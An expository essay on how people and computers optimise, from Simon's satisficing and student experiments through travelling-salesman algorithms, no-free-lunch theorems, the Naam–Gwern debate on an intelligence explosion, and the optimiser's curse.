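# Machine search and human judgement in bounded and open-ended problems

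## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Optimisation means finding the best available option by a stated measure. Examples include finding the shortest route, the cheapest diet that covers a list of nutrients, or the production plan with the highest profit. People do it informally every day, and since the 1940s mathematicians and engineers have written procedures that let computers do it. A common view is that people optimise badly in all but very simple situations, and that computers beat them wherever someone can write down the options and the measure. A common reply is that the computer's advantage shrinks or vanishes when the problem is unclear, results arrive slowly and the world changes in the meantime.

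Evidence can test both statements, but each of them runs several different assertions together.

### Simon's argument

The claim about people goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know their options and can work out which is best. Simon explained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that this requires them to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank those values consistently, and know which outcomes follow from each choice, or at least how probable they are. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations "in actual human choice situations of any complexity".

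In Simon's alternative, which he called satisficing, the chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first that is good enough. "Good enough" means above a threshold, the aspiration level, which rises when good options turn up easily and falls when they don't. Simon's example is someone selling a house who must answer each offer before seeing the next. The optimal policy is to accept an offer on any day only if it exceeds the price the seller can expect by waiting and choosing optimally from then on. If the house is certain to sell on the last day, the seller can compute these thresholds by working backwards from that day. But the calculation requires the probability of every offer on every future day. Ordinary sellers don't know these probabilities, so they start with a high asking price and adjust it as offers come in.

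In chess, looking for a clearly winning line can take far less work than looking for the best one. A middle-game position has roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next eight moves by each side. When Simon looked for a clearly winning line in two such positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations.

In a companion paper of 1956, Simon turned from the chooser to its environment and examined how little calculation an organism needs to survive there. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later comment that natural selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing", since a survivor only has to be fitter than its losing competitors. Both papers became chapters of Simon's book *Models of Man* (1957). Wheeler (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality*, traces the term "bounded rationality" to the same book.

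People who repeat the claim tend to leave out that Simon also applied it to machines. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon spoke of "the limited computational powers of men and computers". Two years earlier, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he had written that finding the best tour through a large set of cities was beyond any computer, "present and prospective". That forecast has not held up well, but a computer that stops at a good answer because the best one would take too long is still satisficing, as a person would be.

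He also counted very few problems as "very simple". In one experiment, people see a random sequence of two symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and are paid for each correct guess of the next one. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists who had taken part in the experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

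### The terms, on a delivery round

Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit ten addresses and return. The *search space* is the set of all candidate solutions, here the 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders in which the van could visit the addresses. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the total distance. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns a score to a candidate. Here it can be a short program that adds up distances from a table, but in other problems it is a simulator, a laboratory test or a person's judgement.

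The *optimality gap* measures how far a solution falls short of the best possible one. If the driver's round has length L and the shortest possible round has length L*, then

gap = (L − L*) / L* × 100%.

A driver who takes 84 km when the shortest route is 80 km has a gap of 5%. With twenty addresses there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so checking them all is impractical.

### Three different claims

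"People are poor optimisers" can mean any of the following:

1. People miss the best answer.
2. People do worse than a machine that is actually available.
3. People do badly even by the standard of what matters in practice.

The driver's 84 km round is 4 km longer than the best answer, but if the depot's software proposes 86 km, the driver has still beaten the available machine. Whether the extra 4 km matter depends on things outside the problem, such as the number of vans and working days. They hardly matter for one van on one morning, but for 500 vans over 300 working days they add up to 600,000 km, a significant cost to the company.

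Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, gathered evidence that separates these claims quite well. They had computer science students write programs for two tasks with a known best policy. In the simpler task, a shopper wants a television. Prices vary across shops, with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Each visit costs 15, and the shopper can always buy from a shop already visited. The best policy is to stop on seeing a price of 789 or less, because another visit would then save, on average, less than it costs. The average total cost under this policy is also 789.

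Fourteen students were told to write the best program they could, and their programs averaged 828, about 5% above the optimum. Another 27 were told to imitate their own shopping habits, and their programs averaged 835, which was not a statistically significant difference. None of the 41 students used the optimal rule. About 30 wrote a rule very similar to that of Simon's house seller, which was to buy at once below a certain price and, after a certain number of shops, to stop searching and take the cheapest seen so far.

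A monopolist in the harder task sets price and quality over 50 periods without knowing two constants in the profit formula. In the fuller of two evaluations, programs written by 57 other students earned on average 32% less than the optimum.

Rosenfeld and Kraus conclude that people "are poor optimizers". The evidence supports this well if it means that people miss the best answer, but much less well if it means that they do badly in practice. A shopper who bought from the first shop would spend 1,015 on average, so the 14 students who tried to optimise achieved more than four fifths of the possible saving. The same calculation weakens their suggestion that the gap grows as problems get harder. It may well grow, but the two figures are hard to compare, because one is 5% of a bill that no policy could cut very far and the other is 32% of a profit that fell below zero for the worst program in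 a smaller sample of cases.

*Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* summarises a 1996 paper in which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein simulated 500 people with different amounts of knowledge. Each simulated person had to decide which of two cities was larger, for all 3,403 pairs from a list of 83. Under one simple rule, a person who recognised only one city chose it. A person who recognised both used the most telling fact on which they differed, such as whether a city had a football team, and ignored everything else. People using this rule got 65.8% of pairs right, matching the best of the five statistical methods it was compared with, and looked up far fewer facts. Picking the deciding fact at random got 64.5%.

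So a method can ignore most of the information and lose almost nothing. But the people were simulated, which leaves open how well real people apply such rules, and city sizes are only one of many environments. An answer that satisfies the chooser also may not be the best one available. Simon's house seller may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory but would still prefer $25,000.

### Is the hard part the space or the score?

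The counter-claim that machines lose their advantage on unclear problems needs a definition of "unclear". Two rival definitions came from an online exchange prompted by "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The essay argues that general methods that use growing computing power, especially search and learning, keep beating methods built on human knowledge.

One reader objected that search makes sense only within a search space, and that existing methods work in spaces with simple descriptions, such as the positions of a board game or the numerical settings of a neural network. In abstract mathematics, philosophy or literature, the reader argued, defining the space is a massive job. Another reader answered that neural networks can in principle represent any computation, so their space is hardly narrow. The first reader agreed that they are general, but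 said the same is true of the space of all possible computer programs. That space is trivial to enumerate and contains a program that maps symptoms to diagnoses perfectly, the reader said, but the program would be very hard to find.

The reply was that a search space only has to contain the solutions. Its definition need not exclude the bad candidates, since anyone who could write a definition that did so would already have solved the problem. On this view, philosophy and literature lack a good objective, which makes their problems ill-posed, and that is not a fault of search. The objector's final response was that literature and philosophy would be dead subjects if they were well-posed, and that a general intelligence ought to cope with vague ideas.

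The side that blames the score seems right in principle, because a wide enough space is easy to specify. In practice the objector also has a point, because whoever describes the space does a good part of the searching in advance. Someone who defines the delivery round as "all orders of ten addresses" has already excluded rounds with two vans and rounds that leave the parcels at a corner shop, and sometimes one of those is the right answer.

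### Five questions for placing a task

The exchange raises two questions about any task, one about options and one about scores. Simon's work suggests three more. A *bounded problem* has fixed options, a fixed objective and fixed rules, and an evaluator can score candidates quickly and automatically. An *open-ended problem* lacks at least one of these features, so the solver must also decide what to consider, what counts as success or when to stop. The table compares the delivery round with running the company that owns the van.

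| Question | Planning the delivery round | Running the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rule generate the options? | Yes, every order of the ten addresses | Only in part; the best move may be a service nobody has thought of |
| Is the score given? | Yes, total distance | No; profit, punctuality, safety and staff turnover pull apart |
| Is feedback quick and cheap? | A tiny fraction of a second per candidate | Months or years, one trial at a time |
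| Does the world stay as modelled? | More or less, for a morning | No; rivals, customers and fuel prices all move |
| Is the goal fixed? | Yes | No; the owners may change their minds about what they want |

Very few jobs have the same answer to all five questions. For example, a wing designer with a wind tunnel may have a rule for generating shapes, a clear score and a fixed goal, but be able to afford only thirty tests.

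People often refuse the options they are given, even when the rules set those options. Simon gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which the payoff depended heavily on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the permitted alternatives and tried to invent safer ones. That fails the exercise, but an actual owner of a hot-dog stand would probably be right to do it.

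People who agree on a goal can still be unable to settle how to pursue it if they have no score for the results. In the mid-1930s Simon studied Milwaukee playgrounds that the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two bodies seemed to share objectives, yet they argued constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other. They couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced. One man thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, the other as a place where children play under adult guidance.

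Then there is the distance between model and world. Simon and three colleagues once worked out how a factory should balance steady production and employment against the cost of holding stock. The full problem was too heavy to compute, so they assumed that all costs followed quadratic curves, and this made the best rule a simple linear one that needed only average expected sales. The rule was optimal for the factory in the equations. For the real factory it was, in Simon's own assessment, satisfactory at best. He thought managers could either find the optimum for a simplified world or a decent answer for a more realistic one, and that neither approach wins in general. A machine's perfect score on a bounded problem is always a result of the first sort, and its worth depends on what the simplification left out. (An evaluator that is itself slightly wrong makes matters worse.)

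People sometimes learn what their goal is only by reaching it. Simon remarked that a person does not know how well he likes cheese until he has eaten some.

### What a fair comparison fixes

Suppose a newspaper reports that software beat people at planning delivery rounds. The report means little unless it also states how much time, computing power and practice each side had, what tools each used, and who the people were.

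Time and computing budget are awkward bases for comparison because a person and a program do different amounts of work in the same time. A chess player examines perhaps 100 lines of play before moving, while a program examines millions in the same minutes. Equal time or equal cost is the right basis for deciding which of them to put in charge, but counting the candidates examined is fairer for learning which searches more cleverly. Where every trial requires a wind tunnel or a chemical synthesis, the number of trials is the right measure for either purpose.

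Tools and practice make the contributions of person and machine harder to separate. The students of Rosenfeld and Kraus worked under generous conditions, with two weeks, a programming framework that handled the routine calculations, a grade that depended on performance, and a further week for revisions after hearing how their drafts ranked. Yet the television rule that beat them, "buy at 789 or below", owed little to computing power and would fit on a slip of paper. The students lacked a theorem that the economist Martin Weitzman had published in 1979, so the contest was partly between them and an economist. The monopoly task depended more on the machine, since its optimal policy used a table of some 50,000 entries, one for each of 50 periods and every combination of the two unknown constants.

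Whether people or machines do better can depend on which people are tested. In the television task, the average program missed the optimum by about 5% and the best by about 0.1%, though the best of the 41 entries probably owed something to luck, since each score was an average over 50 random runs. Novices guess the X's and O's badly, but game theorists guess them well. Teams also differ from individuals. Simon thought large organisations help people cope with the limits of a single mind by dividing a decision among specialists and coordinating the parts. If a test compares one person using a pencil with a program written by a team of engineers, only the program benefits from this kind of organisation.

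## Theory: search when the options and the score are given

The delivery round is a small case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. The problem is bounded in every respect, so computers should have an advantage here if they have one anywhere, though speed explains only part of that advantage.

### How many tours there are

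A round trip can start anywhere, so fix one city as the start. The other n − 1 cities can follow in (n − 1)! orders, which counts every loop twice, once in each direction. The number of different tours is therefore

(n − 1)! / 2.

A computer that scores a billion tours a second could score all 181,440 tours of ten cities in less than a thousandth of a second. With 24 cities there are about 1.3 × 10²² tours, and the same computer would need about 410,000 years.

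A large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are even more ways to arrange 24 names in a list, yet a computer puts them into alphabetical order instantly. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a shortcut for the travelling salesman problem in 1962. The best way to finish a half-completed tour depends on which cities remain and where the salesman is now, but not on the order in which he visited the others. A program can therefore keep the best order for each combination and discard the rest. This takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 10 billion for 24 cities, so the search takes about ten seconds instead of 410,000 years. For 60 cities, though, even this method would need more than 100,000 years.

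### What NP-hardness leaves open

The number of steps needed to sort a list of names grows only a little faster than the length of the list. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of the travelling salesman problem exactly in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the number of cities, such as its square or cube. The problem is NP-hard, so such a method would also yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

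Leonid Levin, one of the founders of this theory, writes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem* that "we have no idea about intrinsic difficulty of these tasks". He recalls a seminar at which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged his colleagues over the multiplication of long numbers, which seemed to need a number of steps proportional to the square of their length. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and later improvements brought the number of steps close to proportional to the length.

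NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the maps that delivery companies meet may be much easier, even if no fast exact method exists. The essayist Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. NP-hardness also concerns finding the exact optimum, but researchers can get close to it on very large maps. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. On an 80 km delivery round, that gap would be about 38 metres.

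Near-optimal tours are not always easy to find, however. For cities on a flat map, some methods guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time, though the running time grows steeply as the percentage shrinks. If the "distances" are arbitrary numbers, like air fares that can make a detour cheaper than a direct flight, even guaranteeing a tour within ten times the optimum is NP-hard.

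### Branch-and-cut: ruling out tours without looking at them

Branch-and-cut can prove that a tour of 85,900 cities is the shortest, even though there are too many alternatives to list. It does this by proving that whole regions of the search space contain nothing better than the best tour already found. In the van example, the depot and ten addresses have 1,814,400 possible tours. Suppose the driver's 84 km round is the best one known.

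1. **Relax.** Give each road between two stops a variable, which is 1 if the tour uses the road and 0 if not, and require exactly two roads at every stop. Then allow fractions, as if the van could use half a road. This turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Every real tour still satisfies the rules, so the shortest tour can't be shorter than the answer. Say the answer is 77 km.
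2. **Cut.** The answer usually isn't a tour, because it contains half-roads or several separate loops. Add a rule that every tour obeys but this answer breaks, for instance that at least two roads must connect any group of stops to the rest. Solve again. After several such cuts the lower bound might rise to 79.2 km.
3. **Branch.** When useful cuts run out, pick a road with a fractional value and split the tours into those that use it and those that don't. Suppose the bound for tours using the road is 84.6 km. The driver already has 84, so the program discards all 362,880 of these tours without scoring any of them.
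4. **Repeat.** Suppose the bound for the remaining tours is 79.8 km and the search turns up a tour of 80 km. If all distances are whole kilometres, nothing can beat 80, and the program stops with a proof.

If the program stops early, it still has a tour and a lower bound on the shortest possible length. The tour can be longer than the shortest one by at most the difference between its length and the bound. Few people who plan a route by eye could give such a limit, even for a good route.

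The method's power comes mainly from cuts. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, working at the RAND Corporation, found a shortest tour of 49 American cities and used cuts to prove by hand that it was optimal. But cuts need an objective with a known formula, because the program must bound the length of tours it has not built. They would not work for a route whose quality depends on a passenger's opinion of the finished trip.

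### Simulated annealing: accepting worse tours for a while

Other methods need only a score for each finished candidate. The simplest is local search, which here reverses part of a tour and keeps the result if it is shorter. The search stops at a local optimum, and the driver's 84 km round may be one. To reach the 80 km tour, the search may first have to accept a tour longer than 84 km.

Simulated annealing allows this. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced it in 1983, borrowing the idea from the slow cooling of metals. Let Δ be the change in length that a proposed reversal would cause. If Δ is negative, the program accepts it. If Δ is positive, the program accepts it with probability

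exp(−Δ / T),

where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls gradually. To decide, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below this probability. Here is a short run from the driver's round, with invented proposals and draws:

| Trial | T | Δ (km) | Chance of accepting | Random draw | Length afterwards (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 87 |
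| 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | none needed | 82 |
| 3 | 2 | +2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 82 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | none needed | 80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +3 | 0.0025 | 0.44 | 80 |

Accepting a longer tour in trial 1 let the search reach tours of 82 km and then 80 km. By trial 5, the search had almost no chance of accepting the same 3 km increase, so it was settling down. A real run makes thousands or millions of trials. Each trial takes little computation because a reversal replaces only two roads, so the program can compute Δ from four distances however many cities there are.

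Annealing supplies no lower bound, so it can't show that the 80 km tour is the shortest possible. If T falls slowly enough, the chance of ending at an optimum approaches certainty, but the schedule that guarantees this can take longer than trying every tour. In practice, annealing depends on good tours lying near other good tours. If the best tour were surrounded by terrible ones, annealing would be no better than guessing.

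### Bayesian optimisation: when each trial is costly

A million trials are impractical if each one takes an hour. Suppose the company now has to plan tours through 100,000 addresses. Annealing takes an hour per run, and the results depend on two settings, the starting temperature and the rate of cooling. The company has time for thirty runs to find good settings.

Bayesian optimisation begins with a handful of runs at well-spread settings. It then fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives every untried setting a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. Where past runs lie close by, σ is small. A common rule for choosing the next run is to take the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, b. When lower results are better, this is

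EI = (b − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (b − μ) / σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the best run so far left an optimality gap of 2.0%. For setting A, which is close to that run, the model predicts a gap of 1.9% with an uncertainty of 0.1. For setting B, which is far from any previous run, it predicts 2.3% with an uncertainty of 0.8. The formula gives an expected improvement of about 0.11 percentage points for A and 0.19 for B. The program therefore spends the next hour on B, although B will probably turn out worse than A. It then adds the result to the model and chooses the next setting.

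A careful engineer might reason the same way, but would find it hard to weigh predictions against uncertainties consistently across thousands of possible combinations of settings. The method requires that similar settings give similar results, and that someone has already chosen the settings and their ranges. Practitioners usually recommend it for fewer than about twenty settings.

### No free lunch

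All three methods use something about the problem besides the list of options and their scores. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that without such knowledge no method beats any other. Let f be an objective, m the number of different candidates scored so far, a₁ and a₂ two search methods, and d the sequence of scores seen. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

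where both sums run over all possible objectives f. Since the scores seen are equally likely under both methods, any measure of success based on those scores has the same average for both.

Four cities have three possible tours, few enough to show why. Suppose each tour is either short or long, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objectives. Someone scores the first tour and finds it short, which leaves four objectives. The second tour is short in two of those four, and so is the third. The first score therefore does not help in choosing which tour to try next, and the same holds for any number of tours and scores. Averaged over all objectives, a method that moves towards longer tours finds short ones as fast as a method that moves towards shorter ones. A person picking tours by eye is also following a search method, so this applies to human intuition too.

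Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials an uninformed search needs to find one of k acceptable candidates among N as (N + 1)/(k + 1). Finding the single best tour among 181,440 takes about 90,700 trials on average, but finding any tour in the best 1% takes about 100. Simon's advice to accept what is good enough therefore shortens the search even when the searcher knows nothing about where the good candidates are.

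The theorem depends on averaging over all possible objectives, and those that assign real tour lengths are a tiny and unusual subset. Ten cities have 45 distances between them, and those 45 numbers determine all 181,440 tour lengths. Reversing a stretch of a tour leaves at least eight of its ten roads unchanged, so neighbouring tours tend to have similar lengths. If the lengths were shuffled at random among the tours, hardly any of the results would correspond to a possible map.

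Igel and Toussaint show that methods tie on a collection of equally likely objectives only if the collection contains, along with each objective, every version made by shuffling its scores among the candidates. For four candidates and two scores, 31 of the 65,535 possible collections meet this condition, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the numbers of candidates and scores grow. Limiting how steeply scores can change between neighbouring candidates is enough to break the condition. When candidates are points on a continuous scale instead of items in a finite list, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds ties only in a few extreme cases.

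Knowing that the theorem doesn't apply to a problem doesn't show which method to use. Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. He attributes the success of travelling salesman programs to thousands of person-years of research, which fitted them to the kinds of map that researchers care about. So when software plans a round better than a driver does, much of its advantage comes from knowledge that other people collected. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from a method's results on a few sample problems, and their warning also applies to contests between people and machines.

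### Many dimensions

Blind trial and error can work when there are only one or two things to adjust. Suppose each setting of a machine must lie within the right tenth of its range. With two settings, one random attempt in 100 succeeds, but with ten, only one in 10 billion does.

Small steps from a reasonable starting point do better, but they also become less effective as the number of dimensions (quantities that can vary independently) increases. On an evenly sloping surface in n dimensions, one direction leads straight downhill and the n − 1 directions at right angles to it are flat. A random direction leads downhill half the time, however large n is, but the average change in height shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 dimensions, a random step changes the height on average by only about 2.5% as much as a step of the same length straight downhill.

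A tour of 1,000 cities has 498,500 possible reversals. If only ten of them would shorten the tour, a program that picks at random needs about 50,000 trials to find one. Good programs consider only roads from each city to, say, its ten nearest neighbours, because a road between two distant cities is rarely part of a short tour. This cuts the list to around 10,000 reversals.

Splitting a problem into parts saves far more. Suppose 24 addresses lie on two sides of a river with a single bridge, twelve on each side. A best tour crosses the bridge once each way, so each side becomes a separate round trip from its end of the bridge. Each side has 12!/2 = 239,500,800 possible round trips. The billion-a-second computer can check those for both sides in about half a second, whereas checking every tour of all 24 addresses together would take it 410,000 years.

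People are good at noticing where a problem splits into parts that barely affect each other. An engineer, for example, looks for the one failing strut instead of altering a thousand at random. A program can do the same if someone has described the parts to it or if it can discover them from the data, but not if all it receives is a score for the whole.

### Optimisation power in bits

Is there a common scale on which to compare a driver, an annealing program and a company's management? The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one actually reached, and compute

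power = −log₂(share).

Each additional bit halves the share of tours that are at least as good. Landing in the better half of all tours counts as 1 bit, and landing in the best 1% counts as 6.6 bits. The single best tour scores log₂ 181,440 = 17.5 bits for ten cities and 73.5 bits for 24 cities. The best of 1,000 random guesses usually scores about 10 bits, and each further bit takes twice as many guesses, so random guessing is not a practical way to find the best tour of 24 cities.

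The scale measures a tour's rank rather than its length in kilometres. A driver who finds the hundredth-best tour of ten cities scores 10.8 bits against the program's 17.5, though the two tours may differ by a few hundred metres.

A more serious problem is that the number depends on the set of outcomes. Adding a second version of each of the 181,440 tours, with a pointless detour to the airport, raises the best tour from 17.5 bits to 18.5, though neither the tour nor the search for it has changed. If the company instead adds a million two-van plans to the original list, and 20,000 of them are better than the best single-van tour, that tour drops from 17.5 bits to 5.9.

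The number of bits also depends on how the tours are ranked. The shortest tour might rank only 60,000th by how many parcels arrive on time, and on that ranking it is worth only 1.6 bits.

Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation power requires a measure over the possible outcomes and the optimiser's order of preference among them. Everyone can agree on both for a delivery round, but neither is given for running the delivery company. Someone can still choose a set of outcomes and a ranking and calculate a figure, but the figure will mostly reflect those choices. The claim that a machine has more optimisation power than a manager at such work has no definite meaning without a stated set and ranking.

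### Does complexity keep machines close to people?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, published in early 2014, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used the difficulty of such problems to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better and better machines, faster and faster. His example was chemistry, where exact calculations are infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and least accurate approximations take time proportional to the square of the number of particles.

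If designing intelligence follows the same square law, a machine twice as capable as the team that built it could design a successor √2 times as capable as itself, a gain of about 40%. The successor's 40% advantage would yield a gain of only 19% in the next machine, and so on. The product 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … approaches 2, so the process would never more than double the first machine's capability. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised Naam's essays but thought the question involved a chain of probabilities that nobody knew precisely enough.

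Gwern's later reply restates the argument more generally, to cover all the tasks an intelligent agent might face. In this version, most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes such as NP-hard (premise 1), and these tasks can be solved only at small sizes (2). The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than other agents (3), gains only slightly more from them (4), and has little effect in the long run (5).

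The travelling salesman problem shows how much premise 3 matters. If a person or machine can just manage 24 cities by checking every tour, one that works 1,000 times faster can manage only 26. If both use Held and Karp's shortcut and the slower one can just manage 24 cities, the faster one can manage 33.

**Approximation.** Gwern replies to the first premise that hardly anyone needs an exact answer to the worst case. Companies plan routes with programs that come within a percent or so of the optimum, and most delivery routing problems are not worst cases. In this respect the travelling salesman problem counts against Naam, who cited it as exponentially hard "at least to find an exact solution". But we can only know that an approximation is good if we can measure how good it is. The 0.0474% figure for the world tour came from a lower bound, and no such bound exists for a business strategy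 or a novel, so in this form the reply holds only for bounded problems.

Gwern adds that a solver can change the problem. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots steer badly can paint lines on the floor. This works well outside bounded problems, but it favours whoever is better at seeing which change would help. Complexity theory has no results on whether people or machines are better at this.

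**Constant factors.** Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one is thousands of times faster. As the 26 cities show, this hardly matters for exhaustive search, but it matters a great deal for approximate methods whose running time grows roughly in line with the number of cities. With these methods, a 1,000-fold speed-up allows nearly 1,000 times as many cities. This reply therefore depends on the previous one, and also on fast evaluation, since a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster gains little if every trial is a product launch that takes a year.

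Constant factors may even favour people in some work. Levin devised a universal search procedure that is as fast as any other on every problem of this type, up to a constant factor. It tries programs in order of their length plus the logarithm of their running time, so each unnecessary bit in a program doubles the time. No one knows whether the constant has to be enormous. Levin suspects that it doesn't, though he calls this "just a feeling". Human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can also prove theorems, which suggests to him that there is an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing.

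Naam's calculation assumes fixed resources, but the machine could be given more computing. Under his square law, doubling capability takes four times as much computing. That slows progress without capping it, since a million times more computing allows about ten doublings. If difficulty instead doubles with each unit of capability, the same increase adds only about twenty units. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how difficulty grows with capability, which nobody has measured. More computing helps most where a computer can score the candidates. Elsewhere the scarce resource is experiments, customers or time.

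**Small advantages.** Against premise 4, Gwern argues that slight superiority can bring large rewards, particularly in competition. Saving 1 or 2% through better planning can raise profit by a much larger percentage. For example, a haulier with sales of £100 million and costs of £97 million, including £50 million for transport, would raise its profit from £3 million to £4 million by cutting its transport bill by 2%. The problem need not be bounded, since elections and patent races also reward narrow winners, but the advantage must be real and must lie in whatever decides the outcome.

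Advantages also compound over repeated trials. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with Komodo, a chess program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that is treated as a 94% chance of winning, Komodo has a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The real figures would differ somewhat because the formula counts a draw as half a win. Advantages compound in long projects too. If a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time, against 36% for someone at 98%.

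Compounding also occurs in open-ended problems, but it magnifies errors as readily as gains. A wrong decision early in an open-ended project can make fifty excellent steps worthless. Neither side may know whose steps are better, whereas in chess the rules stay fixed and thousands of rated games establish who is stronger.

Gwern's replies defeat the general argument, which fails if any one of its premises does. The narrower claim about machines designing machines is harder to settle. Gwern's most scornful objection to it is that a machine could always match itself by copying itself. That objection applies only to an early version of the claim, in which Naam divided by √2 when he should have multiplied, and so had each machine designing a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But neither version implies a limit on how far a machine can surpass people at a given task. A machine can beat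 every human player at Go without playing perfectly, because people don't play perfectly either.

By September 2026 Naam's case rested much less on complexity classes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates from recent data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Against this, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites a report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. Much of the data behind that guess is not public. Naam does expect "narrow superintelligence" in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where software can generate unlimited practice and check the answers almost perfectly.

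## Theory: search when the score is only an estimate

Anyone with a map can check the length of a delivery round, but few decisions have such a reliable score. Suppose the delivery company wants to open a second depot. An analyst estimates the profit from each of ten sites, and the company picks the site with the highest estimate. The company wants actual profit, so the estimate is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A stronger search will find sites with higher estimates, but whether those sites are better depends on the errors in the estimates.

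### The optimiser's curse

Let v be a site's true profit and e its estimate. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that the error e − v averages zero for any site named in advance. The winner, w, is not named in advance, because the company picks it for its high estimate. If b is the site that is truly best, then

e(w) − v(w) ≥ e(w) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no site is truly better than b, and the second because no site has a higher estimate than w. The last quantity averages zero, so the first averages zero or more. The winner therefore tends to look better than it is, even though no single estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof.

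If all n sites are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the winner's average overestimate is the expected value of the largest of the n errors. The chance that all n errors lie below x is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single error does. Under this distribution, the largest error averages 0.56σ for two sites, 0.85σ for three, 1.54σ for ten, 3.24σ for 1,000 and 4.86σ for a million. With σ at £100,000, the best-looking of ten equal sites appears, on average, £154,000 better than it is.

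To see why the figure grows so slowly, set σ = 1 and call the largest of the n errors X. For any positive t, exp(tX) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all n errors, and each term of that sum averages exp(t²/2). The average of X is therefore at most (ln n)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). Squaring the number of sites therefore raises the bound by only about 41%.

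The curse is worst when all the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ equals σ, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54σ. Their original paper gave 0.22σ because of a programming error, which they corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. If every estimate depends on the same forecast of fuel prices, a wrong forecast raises or lowers them together and does not favour one site over another.

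### When the options really differ

Suppose the true profits of the sites follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The estimates then have variance τ² + σ². The covariance between a site's profit and its estimate is τ², because the error is unrelated to the profit. For normal quantities, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The expected true profit is therefore

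E[v | e] = μ + (e − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The formula also holds for the winner, because once its own estimate is known, the other sites' estimates add no information about its error. If τ and σ are both £100,000, the winner's true advantage over an average site is, on average, half its apparent advantage. Let m be the expected value of the largest of n standard normal numbers, which is 1.54 when n is 10. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds μ by m√(τ² + σ²), while its true profit exceeds μ by m τ²/√(τ² + σ²). Both amounts grow with n, so comparing more sites still raises the winner's expected true profit.

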